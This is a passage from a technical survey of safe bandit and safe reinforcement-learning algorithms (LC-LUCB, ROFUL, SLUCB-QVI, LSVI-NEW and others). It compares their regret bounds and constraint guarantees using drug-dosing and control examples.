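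In the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, every dose above zero is equally informative, so this advantage disappears. Treating 1,000 patients at any such dose would put the limit on expected cost at about 0.55. A builder should measure the noise at several doses before relying on either growth rate.

### How far the set reaches towards the best action

With several features, the certified set grows at different speeds in different directions. For regret, the direction that matters most runs from the safe starting action x₀ to the best safe action x\*. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a minimum for how far the certified set extends along this line. They assume that the learner can take any mix γx\* + (1 − γ)x₀ with γ between 0 and 1. This holds if the action set is *star-convex* around x₀, meaning that it contains the whole straight line from x₀ to each of its members. Every convex set that contains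 x₀ is star-convex around it. So are some non-convex sets, such as any dose of drug A or any dose of drug B but not both, where x₀ is taking neither drug.

Let P be the pessimistic cost of x\*. It consists of the known cost of the component parallel to x₀, the estimated cost of the orthogonal component, and an allowance for error, αβ‖x\*‖. Here ‖x\*‖ is the length of the orthogonal component weighted by past data, so it shrinks as the learner tests that direction. The multiple α lets the builder widen the cost confidence set, though α = 1 is enough. All three parts change in proportion along the line, so the mix has pessimistic cost

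(1 − γ)c₀ + γP

If P is at most τ, the learner can certify x\* itself. If not, the certified part of the line ends where this expression equals τ, which gives

γ = (τ − c₀)/(P − c₀)

It remains to bound P. The true cost of x\* is at most τ, because x\* is safe. The estimate can be too high by at most β‖x\*‖, and the allowance adds αβ‖x\*‖. Therefore

γ ≥ (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + (1 + α)β‖x\*‖)

In the one-drug example, x₀ is a dose of zero, x\* is a dose of 0.60 and α is 1. After 1,000 patients at dose 0.30, β is about 1.24 and ‖x\*‖ is 0.60/√90, or 0.063. Their product, β‖x\*‖, is 0.079. The bound is then γ ≥ 0.30/(0.30 + 0.157), or 0.66, which guarantees a certified dose of at least 0.39. The table shows a higher dose, 0.48, because it is for an estimate that is exactly right, while the bound also covers the highest estimate the confidence set permits.

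The formula also shows that the certified set grows more slowly when the starting margin is small. If β‖x\*‖ is 0.05, the set covers at least 75% of the line with a margin of 0.30, 50% with a margin of 0.10, and 17% with a margin of 0.02. To cover 90%, β‖x\*‖ has to fall to one eighteenth of the margin, so a margin one third as large needs about nine times the data.

Early on, a small margin also makes each measurement less informative, because the learner can move only a short way from x₀. Let v be the amount of data in the direction of x\*, scaled so that playing x\* once adds 1 and playing a mix adds γ². While v is small, the bound is roughly γ = (τ − c₀)√v/(2β), so each round adds about (τ − c₀)²v/(4β²), which is a fixed percentage of v. With β = 1 and a margin of 0.10, v grows by 0.25% per round and doubles about every 280 rounds. With a margin of 0.05, it doubles about every 1,100 rounds.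 The length of this slow start grows with the inverse square of the margin.

### Exploring first

Safe-LUCB, the 2019 algorithm of Amani and colleagues, starts by playing random safe actions while the set is still small. The length of this phase depends on the slack at the optimum, Δ, which is how far the cost of the best safe action lies below the threshold. Amani and colleagues call Δ the "safety gap", but Pacchiano and colleagues use that name for the starting margin τ − c₀, so the term means different quantities in the two papers' bounds.

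The required length follows from a short calculation. Let λ₋ measure how much the random actions vary in the direction where they vary least. After T′ random rounds, with high probability, V contains at least λ + λ₋T′/2 of data in every direction. The error allowance for any action is then at most βL/√(λ + λ₋T′/2). The pessimistic cost exceeds the true cost by at most twice that allowance, so the learner can certify the best action once twice the allowance is no more than Δ. Solving for T′ gives

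T′ ≥ 8L²β²/(λ₋Δ²) − 2λ/λ₋

(Amani and colleagues also include the size of the matrix that relates cost to loss, which is 1 here.) Halving Δ roughly quadruples the amount of exploration.

In the drug example, suppose the largest tablet is 0.50. The best safe dose is then 0.50, with a cost of 0.25 and a slack of 0.05, and the learner is sure to certify it after about 7,800 patients at dose 0.30. If the largest tablet is 0.55, the slack is 0.025 and the number rises to about 41,000. The number also depends on how the learner randomises. Doses spread evenly between 0 and 0.30 give only a third as much information per patient as doses of exactly 0.30. Amani and colleagues describe a version that draws random actions only from the outer surface of a safe set.

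After the exploration phase, the certified set contains the best action, and Safe-LUCB performs like an ordinary algorithm without a safety limit. The number of exploration rounds grows only logarithmically with T, so total regret is of order √T. This requires Δ to be positive and the learner to know Δ or a lower bound on it.

When Δ is zero, the learner can never certify the best action, so it loses some reward in every round after exploration. The loss per round shrinks as 1/√T′, where T′ is the number of exploration rounds, so total regret grows as T′ + T/√T′. Exploring for about T^(2/3) rounds minimizes this sum and gives regret of the same order. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 if it grew as √T.

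Unfortunately, Δ is usually 0 when the limit matters. If more of the drug is always better, the best safe dose is exactly at the threshold unless something else, like tablet size, stops the learner earlier. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) notes that safe Gaussian-process methods also typically assume that the limit does not bind at the optimum.

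Amani and colleagues also offer a variant for an unknown Δ. It computes a lower confidence bound on Δ as it explores and stops exploring once that bound implies it has enough data. In their simulation it did better than assuming Δ = 0, but they give no separate regret analysis for it, and its worst-case regret remains T^(2/3).

### Exploring through optimism about reward

In each round, LC-LUCB, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, chooses the action in the certified set with the highest optimistic reward. It has no separate exploration phase and does not need to know Δ. Because the best action may lie outside the certified set, a learner using ordinary optimism could settle on an action that looks good inside the set and never collect the data needed to enlarge it. LC-LUCB avoids this by widening the confidence set for the reward but not the one for the cost. This raises the optimistic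 reward of actions in poorly tested directions, and testing those directions enlarges the certified set.

The amount of widening comes from the formula for γ. Let C stand for β‖x\*‖, and let the reward confidence set be α_r times its usual width. Compared with x\*, the furthest certified mix loses (1 − γ) of the difference in reward between x\* and x₀. That difference is at most 1 − r₀, where r₀ is the reward of the starting action and 1 is the highest possible reward. In return, the extra optimism adds at least γ(α_r − 1)C to the mix. Substituting the minimum γ shows that the gain covers the loss whenever

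(α_r − 1)(τ − c₀) ≥ (1 + α)(1 − r₀)

C cancels, so one fixed multiple works in every round. With α = 1, that multiple is α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). A starting action with reward 0.5 needs α_r = 11 if its margin τ − c₀ is 0.10, and about 4.3 if it is 0.30.

Regret grows in proportion to this multiple, and its order is (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T, up to logarithmic factors. With two features, r₀ = 0.5, a margin of 0.10, noise of 0.3, δ = 5%, and the remaining constants equal to 1, the full bound guarantees regret below 0.5 per round only after about 160,000 rounds. A learner that never left x₀ would lose at most 0.5 per round. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how regret scales, while simulations are better for predicting performance in a short trial. In simulations with ten features, Pacchiano and colleagues found lower regret with their algorithm than with Safe-LTS, an earlier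 algorithm that explores by random sampling, and the problem became harder as the threshold fell.

The bounds of LC-LUCB and Safe-LUCB are not directly comparable, because LC-LUCB uses direct measurements of the cost, while Safe-LUCB has to infer the cost from the losses. Pacchiano and colleagues say that LC-LUCB does not automatically carry over to Safe-LUCB's setting, except in special cases such as convex action sets where cost and loss coincide.

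The basic version of LC-LUCB assumes that the learner knows r₀ and c₀. If it doesn't, it can first repeat the starting action to estimate them, which adds regret of order log(T/δ) times the larger of (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² and 1/(1 − r₀). The method changes little when there are several limits. It certifies an action only if the action passes all of them, and the smallest margin replaces τ − c₀ in the regret bound. A drug with a margin of 0.30 for liver damage and 0.05 for kidney damage has the same regret bound as a drug with a single margin of 0.05.

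### What no algorithm can avoid

Some of this cost comes with the problem itself. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, if T is large enough, for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least

max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) )

The first term is the regret from ordinary learning with d features, and the second is the regret due to safety. The second term depends on the margin in the same way as the slow start calculated above, which lasts for a number of rounds proportional to 1/(τ − c₀)², with a loss of up to 1 − r₀ in each. With two features, r₀ = 0.5 and 250,000 rounds, the first term is about 17. The second is about 2 at a margin of 0.10, where it has no effect, and about 240 at a margin of 0.01. These values are small compared with the 125,000 that a learner could lose in total, so the bound establishes the trend but does not predict the actual loss. If the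 margin shrinks as fast as 1/√T and r₀ is at most one half, regret must grow in proportion to T. The paper leaves open whether the square in the second term is the best possible.

*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) lets the learner query a simulation of rewards and costs on a quantum computer, so it can estimate averages from far fewer queries. The algorithm's regret bound replaces √T with a power of log T but still contains the factor 1 + (reward gap of the starting action)/(starting margin). The paper also proves that on some problems the regret must be at least of the order of the reward gap times the smaller of T and 1/margin, even if the learner is given the exact margin. A quantum learner can always measure its queries and use them as ordinary samples, so this lower bound also applies to ordinary learners, although it is weaker than the one above when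 the margin is small. For learners that choose whole policies over many steps, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise proves a lower bound on regret that rises as the starting margin falls.

The √T term is harder to avoid when the limits are unknown. In a linear problem with known limits, the best action lies at a corner of the permitted region. If every other corner is clearly worse, the learner soon identifies the right one, and its regret grows only with a power of log T. With unknown limits, the learner must also estimate the corner's position, and after T rounds its estimate can't be more precise than about 1/√T. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, prove that every method has either regret or total violations of order √T on some problem that would be easy if the limits were known.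 The table at the start of this section has the same pattern, since the learner knows from the beginning that more of the drug is better but approaches 0.60 only at the rate 1/√n.

### Later algorithms

Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm, ROFUL, improves on LC-LUCB's fixed multiple by choosing a direction first and then a distance. It uses the same data to build the certified set and a larger set containing every action that is safe under at least one model in the confidence set. ROFUL finds the action with the highest optimistic reward in the larger set, then scales it back towards zero until it falls within the certified set. The zero action is the safe start and has a cost of zero, so the starting margin equals τ.

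The fixed multiple has to cover the worst case from the first round, while ROFUL's scaling depends on the current estimates and becomes less severe as they improve. ROFUL has the better regret bound when the known limit on the size of the reward weights is loose and the one on the cost weights is tight. Suppose both limits are 1 and the true reward weights have length 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the leading factor in the bound is 3.75 for ROFUL and 4.5 for the fixed multiple. With a threshold of 0.3, it is 10 for ROFUL and 8.7 for the fixed multiple. Simulations showed a similar pattern. Over 30 random problems with thresholds between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret. For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25, the two averages were about the same and the fixed multiple gave more consistent results.

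Thinking in directions also reduces the effect of the number of features. If the best direction earns clearly more reward than all others, the learner soon finds it and then faces a one-dimensional problem like the single drug. Hutchinson and colleagues prove regret of order d²/(reward gap) + √T for this case, so with ten features the long-run regret bound is about ten times smaller than the general one, but the learner must know the reward gap. They also show that the fixed-multiple method achieves a similar bound, so the gain comes mostly from the structure of the problem.

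For action sets made of a limited number of lines from the origin, the same paper gives a second algorithm, Safe-PE, which eliminates poor directions in phases. Its regret is of order √(dT), but with a factor of 1/τ² instead of 1/τ. In a simulation with ten such lines, ROFUL had lower regret despite its weaker bound.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) addresses the time it takes to compute each action. Finding the most optimistic action in a certified set is NP-hard in general, and approximate versions solve 2*d* optimisation problems per round, each with curved constraints. LC-LUCB is easy to compute when the action set consists of finitely many lines from x₀. The optimistic reward on each line is highest at one end of the certified part, so the learner only has to compare those ends.

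S-COLTS, an algorithm for strict limits, uses random noise in place of explicit optimism. It draws a random vector, adds it to the estimated reward weights and subtracts it from the estimated weights of every cost. It then finds the best action under these altered estimates by solving a few linear programs, which are standard and fast to solve, and moves that action towards the safe start until the learner can certify it. Because the reward and the costs share one random vector, there is a constant chance that the altered problem makes the true best action look both permitted and at least as good as it is. Separate random vectors would make that chance tiny when there are many limits, at least in the known proofs.

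S-COLTS is faster, but its regret bound has an extra factor of √d. However, the bound contains the true reward gap between the starting action and the best safe one, where LC-LUCB's has 1 − r₀. If the starting reward is 0.50, the best safe reward is 0.55 and the margin is 0.10, the factor in front of the bound is 1.5 instead of 6. Safely improving on an existing treatment that is already nearly optimal therefore adds little regret.

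Chen and colleagues' algorithm, DOSLB, replaces the certified set with every action that is safe under at least one model in the confidence set, so it needs no starting action. Its regret grows only as log²T on a given problem, while the sum of its violations grows as √T. They argue that many thresholds are less strict than they look, since a slightly higher dose affects a patient in practically the same way, and a limit on expected cost already lets individual costs exceed it.

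This argument is reasonable for small violations late in a run, but the early violations are not small. In the one-drug example, DOSLB has no reason at first to rule out any dose, so it would give about the first 30 patients the full dose of 1, which has an expected cost of 0.5 against a limit of 0.3. DOSLB suits problems where the harm from the worst available action is tolerable for a short time.

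The next table lists the main methods. Its bounds omit logarithmic factors except where they are the leading term. "None" means none with high probability.

| Method | Safe starting action | Order of regret | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB (Amani and colleagues) | Zero action | √T if Δ > 0 is known, otherwise T^(2/3) | None |
| LC-LUCB (Pacchiano and colleagues) | Any known one | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T | None |
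| ROFUL (Hutchinson and colleagues) | Zero action | d√T/τ | None |
| S-COLTS (Gangrade and Saligrama) | Any known one | (1 + reward gap/starting margin)·√(d³T) | None |
| R-COLTS (Gangrade and Saligrama) | Not needed | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |
| DOSLB (Chen and colleagues) | Not needed | log²T | √T |

R-COLTS is the version of Gangrade and Saligrama's method that lets the learner exceed the limits slightly. Its regret bound does not contain the starting margin, which appears only in the bounds of methods that never exceed the limits.

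Another way to speed up growth is to pool data. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies N learners that exchange measurements with their neighbours in a network. Averaging divides the noise term in the confidence radius by √N, so four hospitals that share results would halve it. The other terms in the radius do not shrink, and the communication rounds add some regret. The paper's limit is on reward, which may not fall more than a set fraction below a baseline's, but the noise averages out the same way when the learners measure a cost.

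### Where growth stops

If the costs of different actions are unrelated, the certified set never grows. Suppose drug B has a cost of 0.1 in one possible world and 0.9 in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. The learner's data look the same in both worlds until it tries B, so the probability that it ever tries B is also the same. That probability must be at most δ in the second world, where B is unsafe, so it is also at most δ in the first, where B may be the best treatment. This holds for any algorithm and any trial length. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore exclude unrelated actions from their high-probability setting.

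If the learner can give a fraction of each drug's dose, it can start with a tiny dose of drug B, which is safe because of the known bound S and reveals how steeply B's cost rises. The learner can then extend a separate certified range for each drug, even if the drugs are unrelated. The general condition is star-convexity, which means that the action set contains the whole line segment from x₀ to each action. Actions that can't be scaled down, such as surgical operations, don't meet this condition.

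The certified set can sometimes grow without intermediate steps. Suppose the drug comes only in tablets of 0.30 and 0.50. If the estimate of μ is right, the linear model certifies the larger tablet after about 1,800 patients on the smaller one, although no patient has taken a dose in between. But if the tablets are 0.30 and 0.60, the larger one lies exactly at the true limit. The certified limit approaches 0.60 but never reaches it, so every patient receives 0.30 and regret grows by the same amount with each one. With a divisible drug, the learner could have given 0.55 or 0.57. Star-convexity ensures that such intermediate doses exist.

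With several limits, the shape of the safe region also affects how much reward the learner gives up by staying inside it. *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (2023) introduces a measure called *sharpness*, which is related to how hard it is to learn within a given safe region. Corners illustrate why shape matters. A learner that has to stay 0.01 away from each of two limits because of uncertainty can get no closer than 0.014 to the tip of a right-angled corner, or 0.115 to the tip of a 10-degree one. If the best action is at the tip, the same uncertainty keeps the learner about eight times farther from it in the narrower corner.

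Methods that assume only smoothness have a further limit, because they extend the set outwards from tested points. Baumann and colleagues define the region that their robot-control method is guaranteed to explore. In terms of cost, an action a belongs to it if some action a′ already in the region satisfies

cost(a′) + 2β̄ + L·‖a − a′‖ ≤ τ

where L is here the Lipschitz constant and β̄ is the precision the builder asks for. The rule applies again and again from the safe starting set until it adds nothing new. The method guarantees an action within 2β̄ of the best one in this region, and a better action outside it does not count.

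Under this rule, the guaranteed region in the drug example depends heavily on the precision. Suppose L is 1, doses come in steps of 0.01, and the starting set contains doses up to 0.30. With a bandwidth of 0.05 and a noise allowance of 0.01, β̄ is 0.06 and the guaranteed region ends at a dose of 0.35. With a bandwidth of 0.01 and the same noise allowance, β̄ is 0.02 and the region ends at 0.51, but this setting needs many more patients.

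Even with perfect measurements, the method cannot certify safe actions on the far side of an unsafe stretch. Suppose a drug's side effects exceed the limit between doses of 0.4 and 0.7 but not at 0.8. To certify 0.8 from a dose x below 0.4, the learner would need cost(x) + L(0.8 − x) ≤ τ. The same inequality would then hold for every dose between x and 0.8, because those are closer to x, so it would prove the unsafe doses safe, which is impossible.

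The original SafeOpt has the same restriction. Baumann and colleagues mention extensions of it that search for the best action when there are several separate safe regions. If the builder already knows one safe action in each region, the simplest remedy is to give the learner all of them at the start, so that it can expand every region and compare their best actions.

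## Acting over many steps without running out of safe actions

So far, the learner could return to its safe starting action in any round. But when actions change the state, an earlier choice can lead to a *dead end*, a state where every action's cost exceeds the safety limit. The certified action set there stays empty however much data the learner collects.

Suppose a treatment lasts two weeks, and the cost may not exceed 0.4 in either week. In the first week the doctor gives either a fast drug or a slow drug, and neither has side effects that week. The fast drug works better, but one patient in ten becomes dependent on it. In the second week, a dependent patient has a cost of 0.7 if the doctor continues the drug, 0.6 if the doctor tapers it off and 0.8 if the doctor stops it at once. All other patients have an option with a cost of 0.2.

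A per-step certified set permits the fast drug because the drug's cost in the first week is 0, which more data would only confirm. The learner therefore gives every patient the fast drug for its higher reward, and one in ten patients ends up with no permitted treatment.

### Working backwards from the last step

To rule out the fast drug, the learner has to judge each action by its cost and by the states it can lead to. It can do this by working from the last step back to the first, calculating p, the highest probability of staying within the limit from a given point until the end of the episode.

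1. In the second week, p is 1 for a patient who is not dependent and 0 for a dependent one.
2. In the first week, the fast drug gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.
3. The slow drug gives 1.
4. If the allowed risk is 5%, an action needs a value of at least 0.95, so the slow drug stays in the set and the fast drug goes.

When a treatment has more steps, the learner finds the best value in each state among the actions within the cost limit, then uses it to calculate the values one step earlier.

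A stricter rule allows no risk at all. Xiong and colleagues start with the set of states whose cost exceeds the threshold, then repeatedly add any state in which every action has some chance of leading into the set. An action is safe only if none of its possible next states is in the final set. The rule depends on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are, so it removes the fast drug whether dependence affects one patient in ten or one in a million. In medicine or driving, where almost every action has a tiny chance of disaster, the rule may leave no actions unless the builder decides that some outcomes are too unlikely to count.

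### When every state has a known safe action

The simplest way to deal with dead ends is to assume there are none. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) assume that the learner knows one safe action in every state and its exact cost. The certified set then always contains at least that action, and the learner can check each step separately. Whether this assumption is realistic depends on the system. A robot arm can usually stop wherever it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and no action is safe for the dependent patients in the example.

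The algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, works in a *linear MDP*. Each state-action pair has d features, and the reward, the cost and the probability of each next state are all weighted sums of those features. The expected total reward from an action onwards is therefore also a weighted sum of the features, so the learner can estimate it by least squares. Before each episode, the learner works backwards through the steps. At each step it builds a certified set from the costs measured so far, estimates the total future reward of each action in the set, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It then plays the episode, always choosing the action with the highest estimate. The backward pass concerns only reward, because the assumption already covers safety in later steps.

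The bonus has to be larger than in a single-choice problem. LC-LUCB's fixed multiple only had to cover the reward that one cautious choice loses. In an episode, one cautious action can lead to a worse state and lose reward at every later step, so SLUCB-QVI uses the multiple

κ = 1 + 2H/(τ − c₀)

where H is the horizon. With a margin of 0.10 and five steps, κ is 101, compared with 11 for a single choice whose starting reward is 0.5. Regret is of order κ√(d³H³T), where T is the total number of steps over all episodes.

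If the learner does not know the cost of the safe action, it first repeats that action between 16 log K/(τ − c₀)² and 64 log K/(τ − c₀)² times, where K is the number of episodes. With a margin τ − c₀ of 0.30 and 10,000 episodes, this takes between about 1,600 and 6,500 repetitions. With a margin of 0.10 it takes at least 14,700, which is more than the whole run. So in practice the builder has to measure the safe action's cost before learning starts.

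Amani and colleagues simulated problems with five features, three steps, a cost limit of 0.5 and 10,000 episodes. SLUCB-QVI never exceeded the limit. An algorithm without a safety limit that was given the true cost weights earned more reward than SLUCB-QVI. When that algorithm was not given the weights and instead subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward, larger multiples reduced both the violations and the reward.

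### Gaps in the available actions

In 2025, Roknilamouki and colleagues found a counting error in the regret proof for SLUCB-QVI. The learner fits its estimate of future reward to next-step values that depend on the same data, so the confidence bound must hold for every set of values the algorithm could have produced. The proof has to count how many of these sets differ meaningfully.

If a drug can be given in any dose, a small change in the estimated cost weight changes the highest certified dose only a little, so the count stays manageable. If the available doses instead run from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, a tiny change in the estimate can lower the highest certified dose from 2/3 to 1/3, and the value of the state drops with it. Roknilamouki and colleagues construct a problem in which this jump happens at a different estimate for each state, so the count is at least as large as the number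 of states, which may be infinite.

Such gaps are common outside medicine. A car merging at an intersection can wait for the oncoming traffic or accelerate ahead of it, but any speed in between causes a collision. For these problems the paper proposes NCS-LSVI, which has two phases. In the first, which lasts K′ episodes, the learner takes random actions at a small fixed distance ε from the known safe action. These actions are safe because the size of the cost weights is bounded. After this phase, the estimated cost weights are accurate enough that small changes no longer make the certified set jump. In the second phase, the learner proceeds much as in SLUCB-QVI.

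The method tolerates gaps in most of the action set, but all actions very close to the safe one must be available, and the learner must be able to scale back slightly any action whose cost is within ι of the threshold. Both distances affect the length of the first phase. With five features and ε and ι both 0.1, the formula for K′ gives at least eight million episodes. In a simulation of the merging car, 2,000 episodes were enough for regret to grow sublinearly, and the car never broke its limit whatever the value of K′. However, a separately trained module had already removed the actions that would cause a collision, so the car only had to learn the limit for staying in its lane.

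### When states can be unsafe too

Shi and colleagues dropped the assumption that every state has a safe action. In their model the cost depends on the state, the action and the next state. A state is unsafe if every action could lead to a next state for which the cost exceeds the threshold. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards through the steps and certifies an action only if it passes two tests.

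1. The pessimistic cost is at most τ for every next state the action could lead to.
2. Every one of those next states is certified for the following step.

A state is certified if at least one of its actions passes. In the two-week example, the fast drug passes the first test but fails the second because dependence is possible.

The learner must know in advance which next states are possible, but not how likely they are. If it wrongly believed that the slow drug could cause dependence, it would never prescribe the drug and would lose reward with every patient. If it did not know that the fast drug could cause dependence, it would find out by harming a patient. The learner must also know the cost of its safe policy at each step, and it follows that policy in the first episodes.

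Certifying states makes exploration harder because uncertainty at one step can block choices at another. The learner may have a precise estimate of the best treatment's first-week cost but be unable to choose that treatment because it has not yet certified the second-week states. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about later costs. It also adds one for uncertainty about the cost of the first step, because a different first action would have led to different states. Sublinear regret still requires rewards and transitions to be Lipschitz. Otherwise an action almost identical to the best one could lead to much worse states two steps later.

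With high probability LSVI-NEW meets the limit at every step of every episode, and its regret is of order

dH³√(dK)/Δc

up to logarithmic factors. Here Δc is the safety margin that remains after subtracting two quantities from the threshold:

Δc = τ − (highest known cost of the safe policy at any step) − (largest possible difference in cost between two outcomes of the same action)

The paper computes the last quantity as the largest distance between the features of two such outcomes, multiplied by a bound on the size of the cost weights. With a threshold of 0.4 and a safe policy whose costs never exceed 0.2, Δc is 0.15 if the costs of two outcomes of one action can differ by up to 0.05. If they can differ by 0.2, Δc is zero and the bound is uninformative. Unpredictable outcomes therefore reduce the margin in the same way as a safe policy with higher costs. Despite the similar symbols, Δc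 is a version of the starting margin and is unrelated to Δ, the slack at the optimum.

Shi and colleagues also prove that, if K is large enough, every safe algorithm has regret of at least max(dH√K/(16√2), H/(24Δc²)) on some problem. Their algorithm's regret exceeds this minimum by a factor of about H²√d, which is roughly 220 for ten steps and five features, so a much better algorithm may exist.

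The result applies to *linear mixture* MDPs, in which the probability of a next state is a weighted sum of features of the state, action and next state together. Shi and colleagues rejected the ordinary linear MDP because they said any state in it can eventually be reached from any other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. This is not true of every linear MDP, because a small table of states and actions becomes one if each pair has its own feature, and such a table can easily contain states that a careful policy never reaches.

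### Learning without a known safe action

All the methods above need someone to supply safe behaviour in advance. Two algorithms from 2023 don't need this, but they try only to keep the sum of the excesses over the threshold small.

SUCBVI, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, starts with an empty list of possible next states for every action, which makes every action look safe. As it observes transitions, it adds the new next states to these lists. It counts a state as unsafe only if the state's estimated cost, minus a margin of error, is above the threshold. It then applies the backward rule to find the states that lead to unsafe ones, and plans using only the remaining actions.

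In the two-week example, suppose the measurements have noise of 0.3 and the failure probability is 5%. A dependent patient's lowest cost is 0.6, so the margin of error has to fall below 0.2 before SUCBVI classifies the state as unsafe. That takes data from about 30 dependent patients, out of about 300 who have received the fast drug, after which the algorithm stops using the drug. A learner with a known safe policy would have avoided the harm to those 30 patients.

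With S states, A actions and T steps in total, SUCBVI's regret is of order √(H³SAT), and its total excess is of order √(ST). Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on S or T in either bound. They also bound the excess by S/C_gap + S²AH², which does not grow with T. Here C_gap reflects how far the costs of unsafe states lie above the threshold. This fits the drug example, where the harm ended once the learner had identified the dead end. But with 20 states, three actions and five steps per episode, S²AH² is 30,000, so ignoring constants this bound is lower than √(ST) only after about 45 million steps.

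LSVI-AE, described by Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, handles large state spaces through a linear MDP. It measures cost so that the threshold is zero, and chooses the action that maximises

estimated future reward − Z × max(optimistic cost, 0)

The weight Z is at least k in episode k and rises further whenever the learner exceeds the limit. The authors call this aggressive exploration, because the learner tries doubtful actions early, while the penalty is small, and soon learns which ones to avoid. The method also works when the cost is a smooth function, modelled by a Gaussian process, rather than a weighted sum of features.

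For linear costs, the regret is of order √(d³H⁴K) and the total excess is of order H√(dK). Both exceed the paper's lower bounds by a factor of √(dH), ignoring logarithmic factors. LSVI-AE assumes that every state has a safe action, although the learner doesn't know which one. Its penalty depends only on the cost of the current step, so it would keep giving patients the fast drug.

Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a 10 × 10 frozen-lake grid with hazards, where a move went in the intended direction 90% of the time and sideways otherwise. Over 1,000 episodes of 15 steps, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored safety and had a much lower cost. A common method for episode budgets learned little and did not keep the cost low enough. That method also raises a penalty after each violation, but lowers it after each safe step. In this grid a hazard costs 1 and a safe move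 costs −1, so safe moves at the same step in two other episodes more than offset a violation.

The grid also shows how loose the bounds can be. It has 400 state-action pairs, so d is 400 and H√(dK) is about 9,500, while the worst possible total, with a hazard at every step, is 15,000.

The next table compares the five algorithms. As before, the bounds omit logarithmic factors, and "none" means none with high probability. For NCS-LSVI, the safe action has zero cost, so τ is the starting margin. The table also omits a factor of √log(1/τ) from the NCS-LSVI bound.

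| Algorithm | What the learner or builder must know | Dead ends | Order of regret | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI | A safe action and its cost in every state | Assumed absent | κ√(d³H³T) | None |
| NCS-LSVI | The same, and the size of the region without gaps | Assumed absent | (1 + 1/τ)√(d³H⁴K) + 1/(ε²ι²) | None |
| LSVI-NEW | A safe policy with its costs, and all possible next states | Avoided | dH³√(dK)/Δc | None |
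| SUCBVI | That a safe policy exists | Avoided once identified | √(H³SAT) | √(ST) |
| LSVI-AE | That every state has a safe action | Assumed absent | √(d³H⁴K) | H√(dK) |

The methods with no violations require prior knowledge and apply to fewer problems. SLUCB-QVI and LSVI-NEW need star-convex features, and Xiong and colleagues note that this excludes ordinary tables of unrelated states and actions. A second version of Amani and colleagues' algorithm avoids this condition but limits only the expected cost of a randomised choice. SUCBVI and LSVI-AE do not guarantee safety early in the run, when they have the least data.

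### Computing the safe set from data

In many systems the builder knows which states are unacceptable but not how the system moves between them. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) applies the backward calculation from the start of this section to this case. The method looks for a set of states from which some policy can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The learner may then take only actions that keep it in that set with high probability.

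The method starts with the whole acceptable region as the candidate set.

1. Give every state in the candidate set a score of 1 and every other state a score of 0.
2. From recorded transitions, fit a linear model that predicts the next state's score from the features of the current state and action. Subtract a margin of error from the prediction.
3. Give each state in the set the highest such value among its actions, limited to between 0 and 1.
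4. Repeat the second and third steps for each earlier step, N times in all.
5. Keep the states with a final score of at least 1 − ε and start again from this smaller set, until no more states drop out.

With high probability, the margin of error keeps each score at or below the true probability of staying in the set, so errors at one step can't make an earlier step look safer than it is.

The data dependence that broke the proof for SLUCB-QVI also arises here, because the scores used as targets at one step come from fits at later steps. Hashimoto and colleagues solve this by collecting a separate dataset for each step. They need another fresh dataset at the end, because a set chosen to look safe on some data will look safer on that data than it is. The learner uses one dataset to propose a new set and an independent one to certify it, and keeps the old set if certification fails. The certification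 data must come from a separate run with a fixed policy that doesn't depend on what the learner has found so far, so splitting a single log afterwards is not enough.

The learner can need a lot of data. Suppose the slow drug never causes dependence and has a feature of its own. With the standard least-squares radius at 95% confidence, the learner needs about 3,400 patients without a single case to show that the risk is at most 5%. A one-off binomial calculation needs only 59. The theorem holds for any valid margin of error, so the binomial margin is the better choice for a small table of states. The least-squares margin is worth the extra data when states share features and one patient's outcome is informative about others.

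When N is greater than 1, a learner can also exceed the allowed risk by taking only permitted actions, because each action's score assumes the best possible choices afterwards. For example, each step of a ten-step treatment might offer one action without risk and another with a 4% risk of leaving the safe region. If the allowed risk is 5%, the risky action passes at every step because the remaining steps could be free of risk, but a learner that takes it every time has a 34% chance of leaving the region. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that choosing actions freely at each step loses the N-step guarantee, and advise following the highest-scoring continuation. Another solution is to allow each step a tenth of the risk, 0.5%, and take the highest-scoring action whenever none passes, which keeps the total risk within 5%.

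They tested the method on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car had to keep its position and speed within fixed ranges. Dead ends arise near the edges of the valley, where a car moving too fast can no longer stop in time. They removed the simulator's usual walls so that the car could leave the permitted region. They trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with and without the filter, using 30 random seeds each.

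| | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without the filter | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with the filter | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA without the filter | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with the filter | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

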